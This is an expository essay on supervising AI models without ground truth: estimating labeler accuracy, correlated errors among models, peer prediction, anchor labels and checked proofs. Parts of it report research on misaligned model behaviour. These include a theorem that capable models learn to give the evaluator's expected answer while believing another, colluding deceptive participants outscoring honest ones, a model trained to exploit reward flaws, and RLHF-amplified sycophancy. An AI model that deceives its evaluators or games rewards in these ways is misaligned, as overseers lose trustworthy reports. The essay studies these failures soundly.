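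### Why a strong learner need not copy its teacher

Bayesian reasoning might suggest that a strong student will always end up imitating its supervisor. A Bayesian learner starts with a set of hypotheses and gives more probability to those that predict the data well. If the student considers every hypothesis the supervisor does, enough weak labels should lead it to the supervisor's view.

This does not follow if the supervisor is uncertain between hypotheses. Suppose it assigns equal probability to two hypotheses, that all the programs in a batch work and that none do. It labels each program by a separate random draw from these probabilities, so the labels look like coin tosses. A student with only these two hypotheses cannot reproduce the labels, because both hypotheses rule out a mixture. It needs the further hypothesis that each label is an independent coin toss. A student may therefore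 have to be much stronger than its supervisor to imitate it exactly.

The example depends on the supervisor drawing separately for each label. If the supervisor chose one possibility for the whole batch, all the labels would be the same and the student could match them. The argument also mostly fails for confident mistakes. An engineer who always overlooks one kind of bug follows a definite rule, and a strong student may well have that rule among its hypotheses.

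Even an undecided supervisor only delays imitation, because a strong enough student will have the extra hypothesis. One remedy is to treat weak labels as limited evidence. A standard Bayesian update treats each label as certain, whereas a softer update might only double the odds of the answer the label supports. But ten such labels favoring the same hypothesis could still multiply its odds by 1,024, so the labels' total influence needs a limit too. For example, the first label could multiply the odds by 2, and each later label by the square root of the previous factor. The labels could then never multiply the odds by more than 4, however many there were. The right limit depends on how reliable the supervisor is, which cannot be determined from the weak labels.

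## Agreement among sources with independent errors

One supervisor's labels are not enough to show how reliable it is. Comparing the answers of several sources, such as human raters, weak supervisors or students, can show how reliable each one is, provided that they make their mistakes independently. If their answers are conditionally independent given the correct one, like the reports of Olsson's witnesses, the correct answer is the only thing that links them, so sources that agree with the others more often must be more accurate.

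### The Dawid–Skene model

Dawid and Skene published the standard model of this situation in 1979. Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels*, describe its parts:

- Each question has a correct answer that nobody observes, and each possible answer is correct with some fixed frequency.
- Each source has a table of error rates, called a *confusion matrix*, which gives the probability of each response for each correct answer.
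- Once the correct answer is given, the sources respond independently.

The usual way to fit the model starts with a guess at the answers, such as the majority vote. It estimates each source's error rates from those answers, uses them to improve the answers, and repeats. Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger (2014), in *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data*, point out that this procedure may settle on a solution that is better than similar ones but not the best overall. For yes/no questions, they calculate the error rates from how the sources' answers vary together. If the assumptions hold, the error in their estimates shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so four times as many questions halve it.

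### A case with three sources

Suppose half of the correct answers are "yes", and three sources are right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time, whichever answer is correct. Write "yes" as 1 and "no" as −1. The correlation between two sources is then the average product of their answers. With independent errors, it equals

$$r_{ij} = (2a_i - 1)(2a_j - 1)$$

where *a* is a source's accuracy. The factors for the three sources are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4.

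| Pair | How often they agree | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 74% | 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 |
| 1 and 3 | 66% | 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 |
| 2 and 3 | 62% | 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 |

A developer sees only the agreement rates and the correlations, but can work backward from them. Multiplying the two correlations that involve source 1 and dividing by the third cancels the other sources' factors:

$$(2a_1 - 1)^2 = \frac{0.48 \times 0.32}{0.24} = 0.64$$

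The factor for source 1 is therefore 0.8, and its accuracy is 90%. Dividing 0.48 and 0.32 by 0.8 gives the factors 0.6 and 0.4, which correspond to accuracies of 80% and 70%.

The square root of 0.64 could also be −0.8, which gives accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30%. This solution swaps true and false. Jaffe and colleagues exclude it by assuming that most sources are better than chance. Logical rules can sometimes exclude it too. *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (Platanios, Poon and colleagues, 2017) studies programs that sort phrases into categories such as "city" and "animal". Nothing can be both, but many things are neither. Swapping true and false would put everything that is neither into both categories, which would break the rule.

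Two sources are generally not enough to determine how accurate each one is. A correlation of 0.48 between them fits accuracies of 90% and 80%, but also 98% and 75%. According to *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*, two sources can suffice if the developer can divide the questions into two groups that differ in how often the correct answer is "yes", and each source's error rates are the same in both groups.

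With three sources, "yes" and "no" need not be correct equally often, and a source may make more mistakes on one kind of question than on the other. This leaves seven unknowns: the share of questions whose correct answer is "yes", and two error rates for each source. Three sources can answer a yes/no question in eight ways, and because the frequencies of these must add up to 1, they give seven independent equations for the unknowns. *Independence Tests Without Ground Truth for Noisy Learners* (Corrada-Emmanuel, Pantridge and colleagues, 2020) proves that these equations have exactly two solutions, and that reversing every correct answer turns one into the other.

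Once the developer knows the accuracies, unanimous answers are strong evidence. In the example, all three sources are right on 50.4% of the questions and all three are wrong on 0.6%, so a unanimous answer is correct 98.8% of the time.

### When the common cause is the supervisor

The calculation finds a hidden yes/no variable that accounts for the sources' agreement. The developer assumes that this variable is the correct answer, but the calculation doesn't test that assumption. If the sources are students of one supervisor, the variable may be the supervisor's opinion.

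Suppose three students imitate a supervisor who is right 80% of the time. They copy the supervisor's answers 90%, 80% and 70% of the time, with independent random errors. Their correlations are again 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24, so the method again returns 90%, 80% and 70%, but these are now rates of agreement with the supervisor. The best imitator is right when it copies a correct answer or miscopies a wrong one, which happens 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of the time.

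A fourth student that always gives the correct answer would agree with the supervisor 80% of the time, so the method would assign it an accuracy of 80%.

| Student | Accuracy according to the method | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Imitator 1 | 90% | 74% |
| Imitator 2 | 80% | 68% |
| Imitator 3 | 70% | 62% |
| Truth-tracking student | 80% | 100% |

A developer who trusts these estimates will choose the first imitator over a perfect student. An exact copy of the supervisor would score 100%.

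The data show no sign of this. The four students' answers are independent given the supervisor's opinion, so the Dawid–Skene model fits perfectly. Corrada-Emmanuel and colleagues hoped to test independence without ground truth by solving the equations for each of the four possible trios among four sources. They conjectured that the sources' errors are uncorrelated if all the trios give the same estimates. The four students in the table are a counterexample, because every trio gives the same estimates even though the imitators share the supervisor's mistakes.

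Sources can also violate the assumption without sharing any opinion, because some questions are harder than others. Suppose three sources are always right on the easy half of the questions and right 60% of the time on the hard half, with independent errors. Each is 80% accurate overall. The average product of two sources' answers is 1 on the easy questions and 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 on the hard ones, so their correlation is 0.52. Under the method's assumption, sources that are 80% accurate would have a correlation of only 0.36, so the method estimates their accuracy at 86%.

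### Several supervisors, each with a student

Training students on different supervisors might avoid a single common cause. Li and Cai worked out what this requires when the answers are numbers and the developer wants to know how much weight to give each supervisor's labels. They treat each supervisor's labels as a multiple of the truth plus an error:

$$g_j = a_j f + \varepsilon_j$$

The condition is that each supervisor's error *ε* is uncorrelated with the answers of students trained on the other supervisors. If this holds and there are at least three supervisors, the developer can compare any two using a student trained on the third. For example, if the product of supervisor 1's labels and that student's answers averages 0.6, and the product of supervisor 2's labels and the same answers averages 0.3, then *a*₁ is twice *a*₂.

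These ratios leave the overall scale unknown. Unlabeled data cannot determine it, because doubling every correct answer and halving every *a* would not change any label or any student. If the developer learns the scale from another source, they can calculate the best weights. The scale does not determine whether a student is more accurate than the supervisor that trained it.

The condition can fail even when the supervisors' errors are unrelated. Suppose the truth and one supervisor's error are uncorrelated and vary by the same amount, but students can represent only their sum. A student trained by a second supervisor that labels everything correctly will then give answers that are half the truth plus half the first supervisor's error. The condition also fails if the supervisors share a misconception that the students can learn. Li and Cai acknowledge that a developer cannot check the condition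 with unlabeled data.

### Language models make similar mistakes

Several studies have found that models from different developers do not err independently. Two models that are each 90% accurate and err independently will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions, so measures of similarity have to allow for this chance agreement. One such measure, *error consistency*, divides the agreement above chance by the largest amount possible. If two models with the same 90% accuracy were both right or both wrong on 91% of questions, their error consistency would be (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5.

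Goel and colleagues refined this measure to use the models' probabilities and to count two different wrong answers as a disagreement. They applied it to 130 language models, comparing each with models of similar accuracy from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, and differences in question difficulty did not seem to explain it.

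Goel and colleagues also found that models used as judges favor models that resemble them. Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of the answers from a much smaller model of the same family to be correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. Yet Llama did better on multiple-choice versions of the questions, scoring 51% to the smaller model's 41%. Across nine judges, this preference remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

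*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the same trend across 349 models. Some of the agreement is hard to explain. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, which have no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculated how much such similarity costs a panel of judges. If *k* judges' mistakes have an average correlation of *φ*, the panel is worth about

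$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\varphi}$$

independent votes. Kohli had nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Their average correlation was 0.391, so the nine models were worth only 2.18 independent votes. Adding any number of similar models could not raise this above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

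The models all gave the same answer to 319 of 1,000 questions, and 9.1% of these answers were wrong. If their errors had been independent, about 0.02% would have been wrong. Asking the models to reason step by step made their mistakes more alike. In each of the three most similar pairs, the models came from different developers, so choosing judges from different companies does not reliably prevent shared errors.

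Kohli also tested whether the Dawid–Skene model could do better than a majority vote:

| Task | Majority vote | Dawid–Skene | Best single model | Predicted for independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence follow from another? (MNLI) | 72.0% | 70.7% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| The same, with other sentences (SNLI) | 77.7% | 77.6% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| Which explanation is more plausible? (AlphaNLI) | 88.7% | 89.5% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
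| Which reply is better? (RewardBench) | 92.7% | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The prediction in the last column accounts for some questions being harder than others. On the first three tasks, "correct" means the majority answer of 100 people, so some of the models' shared mistakes may be defensible readings of an ambiguous sentence. But the models' mistakes were just as correlated on RewardBench, which has fixed correct answers.

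Models can also be confident in the mistakes they share. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 difficult science questions. On six of the questions, all four models were wrong. When GPT-4.1 and a Claude model chose the same wrong answer, both tended to repeat it if asked again. The sample is too small to show how common such mistakes are.

Different developers made these models. Students of one supervisor also learn from the same weak labels, so their errors are probably even less independent.

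### Peer prediction

*Peer prediction* scores an answer by how much it helps to predict other people's answers. Economists developed it to reward honest reports, such as product reviews, that nobody can check. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, adapted it to language models. Several *participants* answer the same question, and another model, the *expert*, makes predictions about their answers:

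1. Choose one participant as the source and another as the target.
2. Have the expert estimate the probability of the target's answer.
3. Show the expert the source's answer and have it estimate the probability again.
4. Give the source a score equal to the increase in the logarithm of the probability:

$$\log P(\text{target's answer} \mid \text{source's answer}) - \log P(\text{target's answer})$$

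5. Repeat this for all pairs and all experts, and average each participant's scores as a source.

The source gains 1 bit if its answer raises the probability from 20% to 40%, and loses 1 bit if its answer lowers the probability from 20% to 10%. No step uses the correct answer. The intuition is that better information helps to predict worse information, but not the reverse. Someone who has solved a tricky problem can often guess where others will go wrong, but someone who fell for the trick can't reconstruct the right solution.

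Qiu and colleagues tested whether peer prediction could make a model truthful again. They first trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. Then they trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer the answer in each pair with the higher peer-prediction score. The scores came from an expert model with only 0.135 billion parameters. This recovered most of the lost accuracy and worked better than training on the verdicts of a seven-billion-parameter model that judged the answers directly.

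Qiu and colleagues also measured how well the scores distinguished honest participants from ones instructed to deceive. The scores did this better when the participants were much larger than the expert. Direct judging did worse than random guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times the judge's size, while peer prediction still worked at a ratio of more than 100. They suggest this is because an expert that can solve the problem alone gains little from the source's answer, while a weak expert has to rely on it, so a helpful answer improves its predictions more and a misleading one harms them more. The same trend appeared with a model that had learned to mislead people through ordinary training on human feedback.

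The scores were less successful at identifying correct answers. Their correlation with correctness was 0.19 with an expert of 0.5 billion parameters, −0.04 with three billion, and −0.16 with seven billion, so wrong answers tended to score higher with the largest expert. The correlation between average scores and average accuracy also depended on the subject. It was 0.80 in mathematics but −0.56 in general knowledge. Qiu and colleagues recommend choosing an expert by testing candidates on tasks with known answers, so this step requires labels.

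### What the guarantee covers

Peer prediction comes with a theorem about *equilibria*, which are combinations of strategies where no participant can expect a higher score by changing its own strategy alone. The theorem states that honest answers form an equilibrium, and that no other equilibrium gives any participant a higher expected score. It relies on several assumptions:

- Each participant has one private "personal answer", which it may report honestly or alter.
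- All participants and experts share the same beliefs about how these personal answers are related.
- The participants try to maximize their scores, and they do not collude.

Qiu and colleagues prove that a large and varied pool of participants and experts can replace the shared beliefs, though honesty is then only approximately an equilibrium. In both cases, the guarantee is about whether participants report what they believe, not whether their beliefs are true, so it also covers a participant that sincerely repeats the supervisor's mistaken view.

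Honesty is also just one of several equilibria. If every participant always answers "yes", all scores are zero, and no participant can raise its score by changing only its own answers. If every participant reports the opposite of its belief, the answers predict one another as well as honest answers do, so the scores are the same.

In one experiment with four participants and a seven-billion-parameter expert, a single deceptive participant scored lower than the honest ones, but when two or three participants were deceptive, they scored higher than the honest ones. An expert with 0.36 billion parameters was less prone to this reversal, though its results were mixed when three participants were deceptive.

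The assumption that each student has a single personal answer is a serious limitation when students are trained on weak labels. Such a student may know both whether a program works and what the engineer would say about it. Suppose each student judges the program correctly 80% of the time and predicts the engineer's label correctly 95% of the time, with independent errors and balanced answers.

| What all the students report | How often two students agree | Average score |
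|---|---|---|
| Their own judgment | 68% | 0.10 bits |
| The label they expect from the engineer | 90.5% | 0.55 bits |

The students earn more than five times as many points by imitating the engineer. If the others imitate, a student that switches to its own judgment predicts their answers less well and loses points. This does not contradict the theorem, which does not cover participants with two pieces of information. But peer prediction, like the Dawid–Skene model, can reward imitation because the students can agree on the engineer's opinion more easily than on the truth.

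### The surprisingly popular answer

Another method asks each person for an answer and a prediction of how others will answer. Prelec, Seung and McCoy introduced it in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (2017). One of their examples is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes, because it is a large and famous city, but the capital is Harrisburg. People who say yes expect most others to agree. People who know about Harrisburg say no, but many of them also expect the majority to say yes. "No" therefore gets a larger share of the votes than people predicted on average, and the method chooses this *surprisingly popular* answer.

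Prelec, Seung and McCoy prove that votes and confidence alone cannot always identify the correct answer, however many people vote. For example, suppose two thirds of a large group of reviewers vote that a program works and one third that it is broken. All of them are 67% sure of their own vote. This could happen in either of two situations:

| | Ordinary program | Program of a kind that hides bugs |
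|---|---|---|
| Chance that such a program works, before anyone looks | 50% | 60% |
| Reviewers who vote "works" if it works | 67% | 89% |
| Reviewers who vote "works" if it is broken | 33% | 67% |
| Correct answer, given that 67% voted "works" | works | broken |
| Average prediction of the "works" vote | 52% | 79% |

In both situations, every reviewer is 67% sure by Bayes' rule, so the votes and confidence are identical and only the predictions differ. For the ordinary program, more reviewers vote "works" than the group predicted, so the method correctly chooses "works". For the other program, fewer do than predicted, so the method correctly chooses "broken", against the majority.

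This method succeeds because no reviewer is certain whether the program works. Each reviewer's prediction is therefore an average of the share of "works" votes they would expect for a working program and the lower share they would expect for a broken one. The actual share is the higher figure if the program works and the lower one if it is broken, so it is above the average prediction in the first case and below it in the second. The argument assumes that the reviewers reason correctly from the same background knowledge, including how often people overlook such bugs.

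Prelec, Seung and McCoy tested the method on questions about state capitals and general knowledge, on dermatologists' judgments of skin lesions, and on estimates of art prices. Overall, it made about a fifth fewer errors than majority voting. A developer could use it to improve the weak labels themselves by asking human raters to predict one another's votes. This could correct mistakes that a knowledgeable minority recognizes, though it would not help with a bug that no rater can see.

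### Asking a student for two answers

A developer could also ask a student for its own answer and for the answer it expects from the supervisor. With one student, the two answers show only whether the student departs from its supervisor. This cannot separate T from R, because they depart from the supervisor equally often and could both predict its answers perfectly. A student can learn to predict the supervisor's mistakes from the weak labels alone, whereas a person who can predict a common mistake usually knows the right answer.

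The developer could compare many students' answers with their predictions of one another's answers, but this works only if each student's predictions depend on what it believes about the question. A student that has seen many weak labels may already know how people vote on programs of a certain kind. If it predicts the reviewers' 67% vote exactly in both situations above, neither answer is surprisingly popular, and its prediction doesn't indicate whether the program works.

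The student's "own answer" also needs a training target. Weak labels are a suitable target for predicting the supervisor's answer, but they don't train the student to answer differently when it knows the supervisor is wrong. An imitator may therefore give the same answer as its own and as its prediction of the supervisor's.

A small mistake in the predictions could then cause a large failure. Suppose all the students are imitators who slip at random, so about 90% of them give the supervisor's answer on every question. If they predict 95%, the other answer is always surprisingly popular. The method would reject the supervisor's answer on every question and, in the example with 1,000 questions, be right on only 200.

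## How much outside information would settle the choice

A single correct answer can tell two students apart even when no amount of unlabeled data can. Students T and R disagree on 400 of their 1,000 questions. If the developer knows that one of them is always right, the correct answer to any of those 400 questions shows which one. A trusted answer used this way is an *anchor label*. The developer often needs only a few anchor labels, but they have to come from a source that is right where the supervisor is wrong.

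### Counting bits

Picking the right candidate out of *k* takes log₂ *k* bits of information, where one bit is the answer to a yes/no question whose two answers are equally likely. A developer might get a thousand students from twenty checkpoints, ten seeds and five learning rates. Since log₂ 1,000 is about 9.97, ten yes/no facts are enough to pick one student if each fact rules out half of those remaining. The same formula applies to truth-like features inside one model, though researchers disagree about how many there are.

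An anchor label supplies at most one bit of information, and less if most of the remaining students give the same answer. Suppose the thousand students agree on everything, except that each has one question on which it alone disagrees with the rest. An anchor label for one of these questions usually rules out only one student, so the developer may need 999 labels.

A capable student could help find informative questions. If it cannot tell whether raters reward accuracy or flattery, it could write two short replies, one flattering and wrong, the other blunt and right, and ask which is better. The question has to be easy enough for a person to answer reliably. Such questions cannot separate the truth-learning student T from the copying student S, because the two disagree only on questions that the supervisor gets wrong. An anchor label for one of those questions has to come from a source other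 than the supervisor.

### Comparing two imperfect students

If neither of two students is perfect, the developer has to estimate which is better. On yes/no questions, only their disagreements matter, because exactly one student is right in each.

Let *q* be the share of disagreements on which the better student is right. The developer checks *n* disagreements, chosen at random, and keeps the student that was right more often. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent observations is likely to stray from its expected value, gives

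$$P(\text{wrong choice}) \le e^{-2n(q - 1/2)^2}$$

If *q* is 60%, the exponent is −0.02*n*. With 150 checked disagreements, the bound is *e*⁻³, or just under 5%.

| Disagreements on which the better student is right | Anchor labels that bring the bound below 5% |
|---|---|
| 55% | 600 |
| 60% | 150 |
| 70% | 38 |
| 90% | 10 |

The bound overestimates the number of labels needed, and an exact calculation for 60% gives about 70. The developer can find the disagreements without labels, then label only those questions. If the students disagree on a tenth of all questions, covering 150 disagreements by checking random questions would take about 1,500 labels.

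The number of labels needed grows slowly with the number of candidates. Suppose the developer checks random questions and wants to be 95% sure of choosing a student whose accuracy is within five percentage points of the best. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 3,500 labels are enough with two candidates, and about 8,500 with a thousand.

Correct answers may be more useful for training a student than for choosing between students. *Weaker Than You Think* (2023) examined methods for training language classifiers on noisy labels. On most datasets, with more than ten correct labels per category, training directly on those labels could beat using them to tune the noisy-label methods. A strong student may need even fewer. In their weak-to-strong experiments, Burns and colleagues put five correctly answered examples in the prompt instead of finetuning. On many tasks, this was competitive with finetuning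 on ground truth for the largest models. Examples with weak labels worked less well.

### Anchor labels for several supervisors

Li and Cai calculate how many anchor labels a developer needs to decide how much weight to give each of several supervisors. They measure the result by *selection regret*, the student's extra mean squared error compared with the best possible weights. With *n* random anchor labels, their method's expected regret is at most

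$$\frac{v^2 d}{n}$$

where *v*² limits the average squared size of whatever the developer cannot already predict about the anchor labels. The number *d* counts the independent ways in which the candidate students differ and which the unlabeled data leave unresolved. With *m* supervisors, *d* is at most *m* − 1, however many features the student uses. Li and Cai also prove that, in the worst case, no method can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor.

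Their two worlds with identical observations are an example. The students are 2*u* + *z* and −2*u* + *z*, which differ only in *u*, so *d* is 1. The truth is either *u*/2 + *v* or its negative. If the developer knows this, one anchor label is enough to identify the truth, because the two functions have opposite signs on every input.

If the coefficient of *u* in the truth could be anything, the developer can estimate it by multiplying each anchor label by *u* and averaging the results. With *n* anchor labels, the expected regret is then exactly 1/*n* in either of the two worlds. Equal weights have a regret of 1/4, so the estimate does better on average when there are more than four anchor labels. With a hundred, its expected regret is 0.01.

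If each supervisor's errors are uncorrelated with the answers of the other supervisors' students, only the overall scale remains unknown, and the number of anchor labels needed to find it does not grow with the number of supervisors.

Deciding whether a student is better than its supervisor is a separate problem, and halving the difference between them quadruples the number of labels needed. Li and Cai simulated many such decisions at once and counted the anchor labels needed to keep the chance of any mistake at 10%. When every decision depended on the same unknown quantity, about 100 to 110 labels were enough for 2 to 256 supervisors. When the unknowns were independent, the number rose from 175 to 749 over the same range. The theory covers squared error and students whose answers depend linearly on the labels, and all the experiments used synthetic data.

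### Rare cases

Random anchor labels may miss a rare kind of question altogether. If it makes up one in 1,000 questions, the probability that 1,000 random anchor labels all miss it is

$$(1 - 0.001)^{1000} \approx 0.37$$

If one kind of case makes up one in 1,000 cases, the developer needs about 3,000 randomly sampled labels to have a 95% chance of including it at least once. If there are ten such kinds, 1,000 labels have about a 1% chance of including them all.

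Li and Cai give an exact formula for the damage when the anchor labels contain no errors. Divide the questions into kinds, where kind *ℓ* has frequency *p_ℓ* and the unknown part of the truth is at most *B_ℓ* in size. The smallest worst-case regret that any method can guarantee is

$$\sum_\ell p_\ell B_\ell^2 (1 - p_\ell)^n$$

Each term multiplies how common a kind of question is, how much is at stake in it (*B*²) and the probability that every anchor label misses it. For the kind that makes up one question in 1,000, a *B*² of 1 adds 0.00037 to the regret after 1,000 labels, while a *B*² of 1,000 adds 0.37. Average error is therefore a poor guide to rare mistakes unless it also reflects how much is at stake in them.

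Checking disagreements avoids part of this problem. If T and S disagree on one program in 1,000, the developer can run both students on a large collection of programs and pick out the ones on which they disagree. But this misses rare mistakes that every candidate makes, as well as disagreements on kinds of programs missing from the collection.

### Ground truth in unsupervised studies

Since a few bits can settle a choice, a study can depend on ground truth without using it for training. For example, Burns and colleagues, in the original study of contrast-consistent search (CCS), used true labels to decide which end of the probe's scale means "true", a step that Farquhar and colleagues call *truth-disambiguation*. This uses only one bit per test set, but it turns a probe that is wrong on 70% of the questions into one that is right on 70%. Burns and colleagues also used the true labels to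 balance the two possible answers in each dataset. They chose the best of ten training runs by its loss, which uses no ground truth.

Canavan and colleagues settled the direction in a similar way, but they also had to choose which layer of the network to read. They chose the layer where CCS worked best on their unmodified math problems. The smaller of their two models has 32 layers, so this choice could add up to five more bits of outside information.

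Some methods depend much more on outside information. Those examined in *Weaker Than You Think* normally use a validation set with correct labels to make decisions such as when to stop training. Without any correct labels, every method in the study did about as well as the weak labels or worse.

One or even six bits cannot contain the answers to hundreds of questions, so a successful probe must get most of its information from the model. But those bits may be what distinguishes the truth from its opposite, or a layer that represents the truth from one that represents somebody's opinion. On a task without known answers, the developer would have to reuse the choices made on another task and assume that they are still correct.

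### When the feedback contains learnable mistakes

A developer can also train the student on correct answers to questions people can check and hope it will be honest about the rest. Friedl and colleagues prove two theorems about this approach. In their code-checking example, an engineer evaluates the model's answers during training, and the model then checks code with failures too subtle for the engineer to detect.

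In their terms, a model is *robustly capable* on the training data if it earns the highest possible expected score on every distribution of inputs used in training. They call a supervisor-imitating student an *evaluation simulator*. Their Theorem 5.1 states that if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes in training, every robustly capable model is a dishonest evaluation simulator. The proof is short:

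1. The score rewards agreement with the evaluator. Where the evaluator makes a learnable mistake, its most likely answer therefore earns more than the answer most likely to be true.
2. A robustly capable model gives the answer that earns more.
3. Under certain conditions, such a model must also have learned how its environment works. It therefore believes one answer and gives another.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyzes a real mistake of this kind, the tendency of human raters to prefer replies that endorse the user's stated view. In the paper's idealized setting, the direction of this bias determines whether training makes a model agree with users more or less. If raters favor their own opinions, the bias should be strongest when they rate replies to their own prompts.

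Theorem 5.1 applies only to models with the best possible training score. Students in experiments score lower, which is how they can correct some of their supervisors' mistakes.

Anchor labels can remove a learnable mistake if there are enough of them on the right examples. Suppose an engineer passes 90% of programs with a certain bug, and someone corrects the labels of a random 45% of all programs with that bug. The share labeled "works" then falls to 0.9 × 55%, or 49.5%, so "broken" becomes the better prediction. If 2% of programs have the bug, this means correcting only 0.9% of all labels, but whoever corrects them has to know about the bug.

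### When the feedback is perfect

Theorem 5.2 assumes that the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some on other inputs. If the training method is indifferent between robustly capable models, it may still produce the evaluation simulator.

The proof compares a scoring rule that rewards the answer most likely to be true with one that rewards the evaluator's answer. These answers are always the same in training, so the same models earn the highest score under both rules. One of these models always gives the evaluator's answer, even outside training, so it is wrong whenever the evaluator would be. A training method that doesn't favor one top-scoring model over another may produce this model, and adding more correct labels for cases where the two answers match would not prevent it.

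Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* explains the theorem's premise. An error-free list of answers gives an AI no reason to prefer the truth to what the questioner believes, so it decides "for inscrutable AI reasons, or just flip[s] a coin". The theorem covers both possibilities, though real training is not a coin toss. Friedl and colleagues call a method indifferent between two models if, for all the developers know, it could produce either. A method that strongly favors one model still counts as indifferent if nobody knows which one. The theorem therefore applies unless developers know that their method favors the honest model.

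### What real training prefers

Harris and colleagues point to evidence that neural networks learn simple functions before complicated ones, so they conjecture that a pretrained model may correct some mistakes in its feedback if the intended behavior is simpler for it than the feedback with its mistakes. The larger students in the first weak-to-strong experiments did copy fewer of their supervisors' errors. But the preference for simple functions can fade during training, as it often did in *From Linear to Nonlinear*.

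This is only indirect evidence about Theorem 5.2, because those students could beat their supervisors by ignoring wrong labels, and perfect feedback contains none. A student that ignores occasional labeling mistakes may still have learned to judge programs by what an engineer would notice.

Developers can also try to create the preference they want. Harris and colleagues trained a small Llama model on answers to political questions, each written from one of four political perspectives and labeled with that perspective. When they then asked for "unbiased" answers, a label the model had not seen in training, it was even-handed 64.8% of the time, compared with 49.8% for a model trained without the labels. The model had scored 82.0% before this training, so the labels prevented only part of the decline. The labels are also outside information, because someone has to know how each answer is biased.

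*Split Personality Training* (2026) trains a second, honest persona into a model to report what the main one conceals. The researchers tested it on a model that Anthropic had trained to exploit fictional flaws in its reward. The persona detected this behavior with 96% accuracy. When they activated it in an empty conversation and told it to talk about itself, it often admitted to the hidden biases and listed some, although its training had included nothing similar. The paper acknowledges that the persona probably relies partly on shortcuts, because another model had written its training data.

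### From easy questions to hard ones

Studies of *easy-to-hard generalization* test more directly whether honesty or skill carries over, by training a model on easy questions with known answers and then giving it hard ones. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) reports that researchers still disagree about the results. One study found that training on easy data worked almost as well on hard tests as training on hard data, while another found that the hardest examples brought the largest gains and easy ones brought very little. Many of these studies divided questions only into "easy" and "hard", so they show little about how far a skill carries over.

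Checking the easy answers carefully seems to help. *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers* (2026) trained a model on its own solutions to grade-school math problems and tested it on a harder set, where it had scored 45.5% before the training.

| Solutions used for training | Accuracy on the harder problems |
|---|---|
| Not checked | 41.4% |
| Correct final answer | about 47% |
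| Correct final answer and reasoning that passed several checks | 51.2% |

The checks rejected about a third of the solutions with correct final answers, mostly for arithmetic errors or inconsistent intermediate values. The improvement was smaller in geometry and combinatorics, where arithmetic checks are less informative.

A verifier that helps on one task may do harm on another. In *When Good Verifiers Go Bad* (2026), training guided by a verifier raised a vision-language model's accuracy on new math questions from 65% to 73%. On MMMU, a test that covers many academic subjects, the same method raised accuracy by 3.8 points on the questions used in training but lowered it by 0.8 points on new ones. Across six combinations of model and verifier, accuracy improved on the training questions in five but on new questions in only two, so a developer who could check only the training questions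 would have judged the method a success.

The researchers in all these studies could grade the hard questions. The simulator in Theorem 5.2 does well on any question the evaluator can answer, however hard it is for the model. Success on such tests shows that a skill carries over to harder questions, but not that the model would contradict a mistaken evaluator.

### Machine-checked proofs

Some sources of truth do not depend on human judgment of the answer. A proof checker, for example, is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic. People can rely on its verdict even if they cannot find or follow the proof themselves.

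*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) divides tasks into three types according to what determines the correct answer:

- In a *fully verifiable* task, the question alone determines the answer, though working it out may take too much computation.
- In an *ideally verifiable* task, some additional information makes the answer easy to check, as the factors of 91 do when the question is whether it is prime.
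- In an *unverifiable* task, what counts as correct depends partly on who is judging.

Proof checkers can supply a very large number of anchor labels for software. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter model to write programs together with proofs that they meet their specifications, using proof checkers to grade the results. The model's success rate at generating code rose from 17.2% to 36.6% on a test with a programming language and a proof checker that were not used in training. The training therefore carried over to another formal system, but a machine could still check the new tasks.

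Less formal reasoning is harder to cover. *Theoria* (2026) tries to turn a model's reasoning into steps that a judge can check, and certifies the answer only if this works. On 65 graduate-level science questions, the results were:

| | Correct answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Certified | 33 | 1 |
| Not certified | 26 | 5 |

The certified answers were 97.1% correct, but they covered only 52.3% of the questions. The system declined 26 correct answers because it could not turn their reasoning into checkable steps. If the questions whose answers a system can certify differ from the rest, a student's accuracy on them may be a poor predictor of its accuracy on the others.

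A proof shows only that a program meets its specification. If the specification omits something people care about, such as keeping passwords secret, a proof checker will accept a program that leaks them. Someone still has to judge whether the specification describes what people want.

### Outcomes revealed later

Time and better instruments can also supply anchor labels. Friedl and colleagues give the example of Neptune, which is too faint to see with the naked eye. Astronomers inferred its existence and position from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. In September 1846, Johann Galle observed it through a telescope, one degree from its calculated position. Forecasts, medical diagnoses and predictions about whether a program will crash can be tested in the same way.

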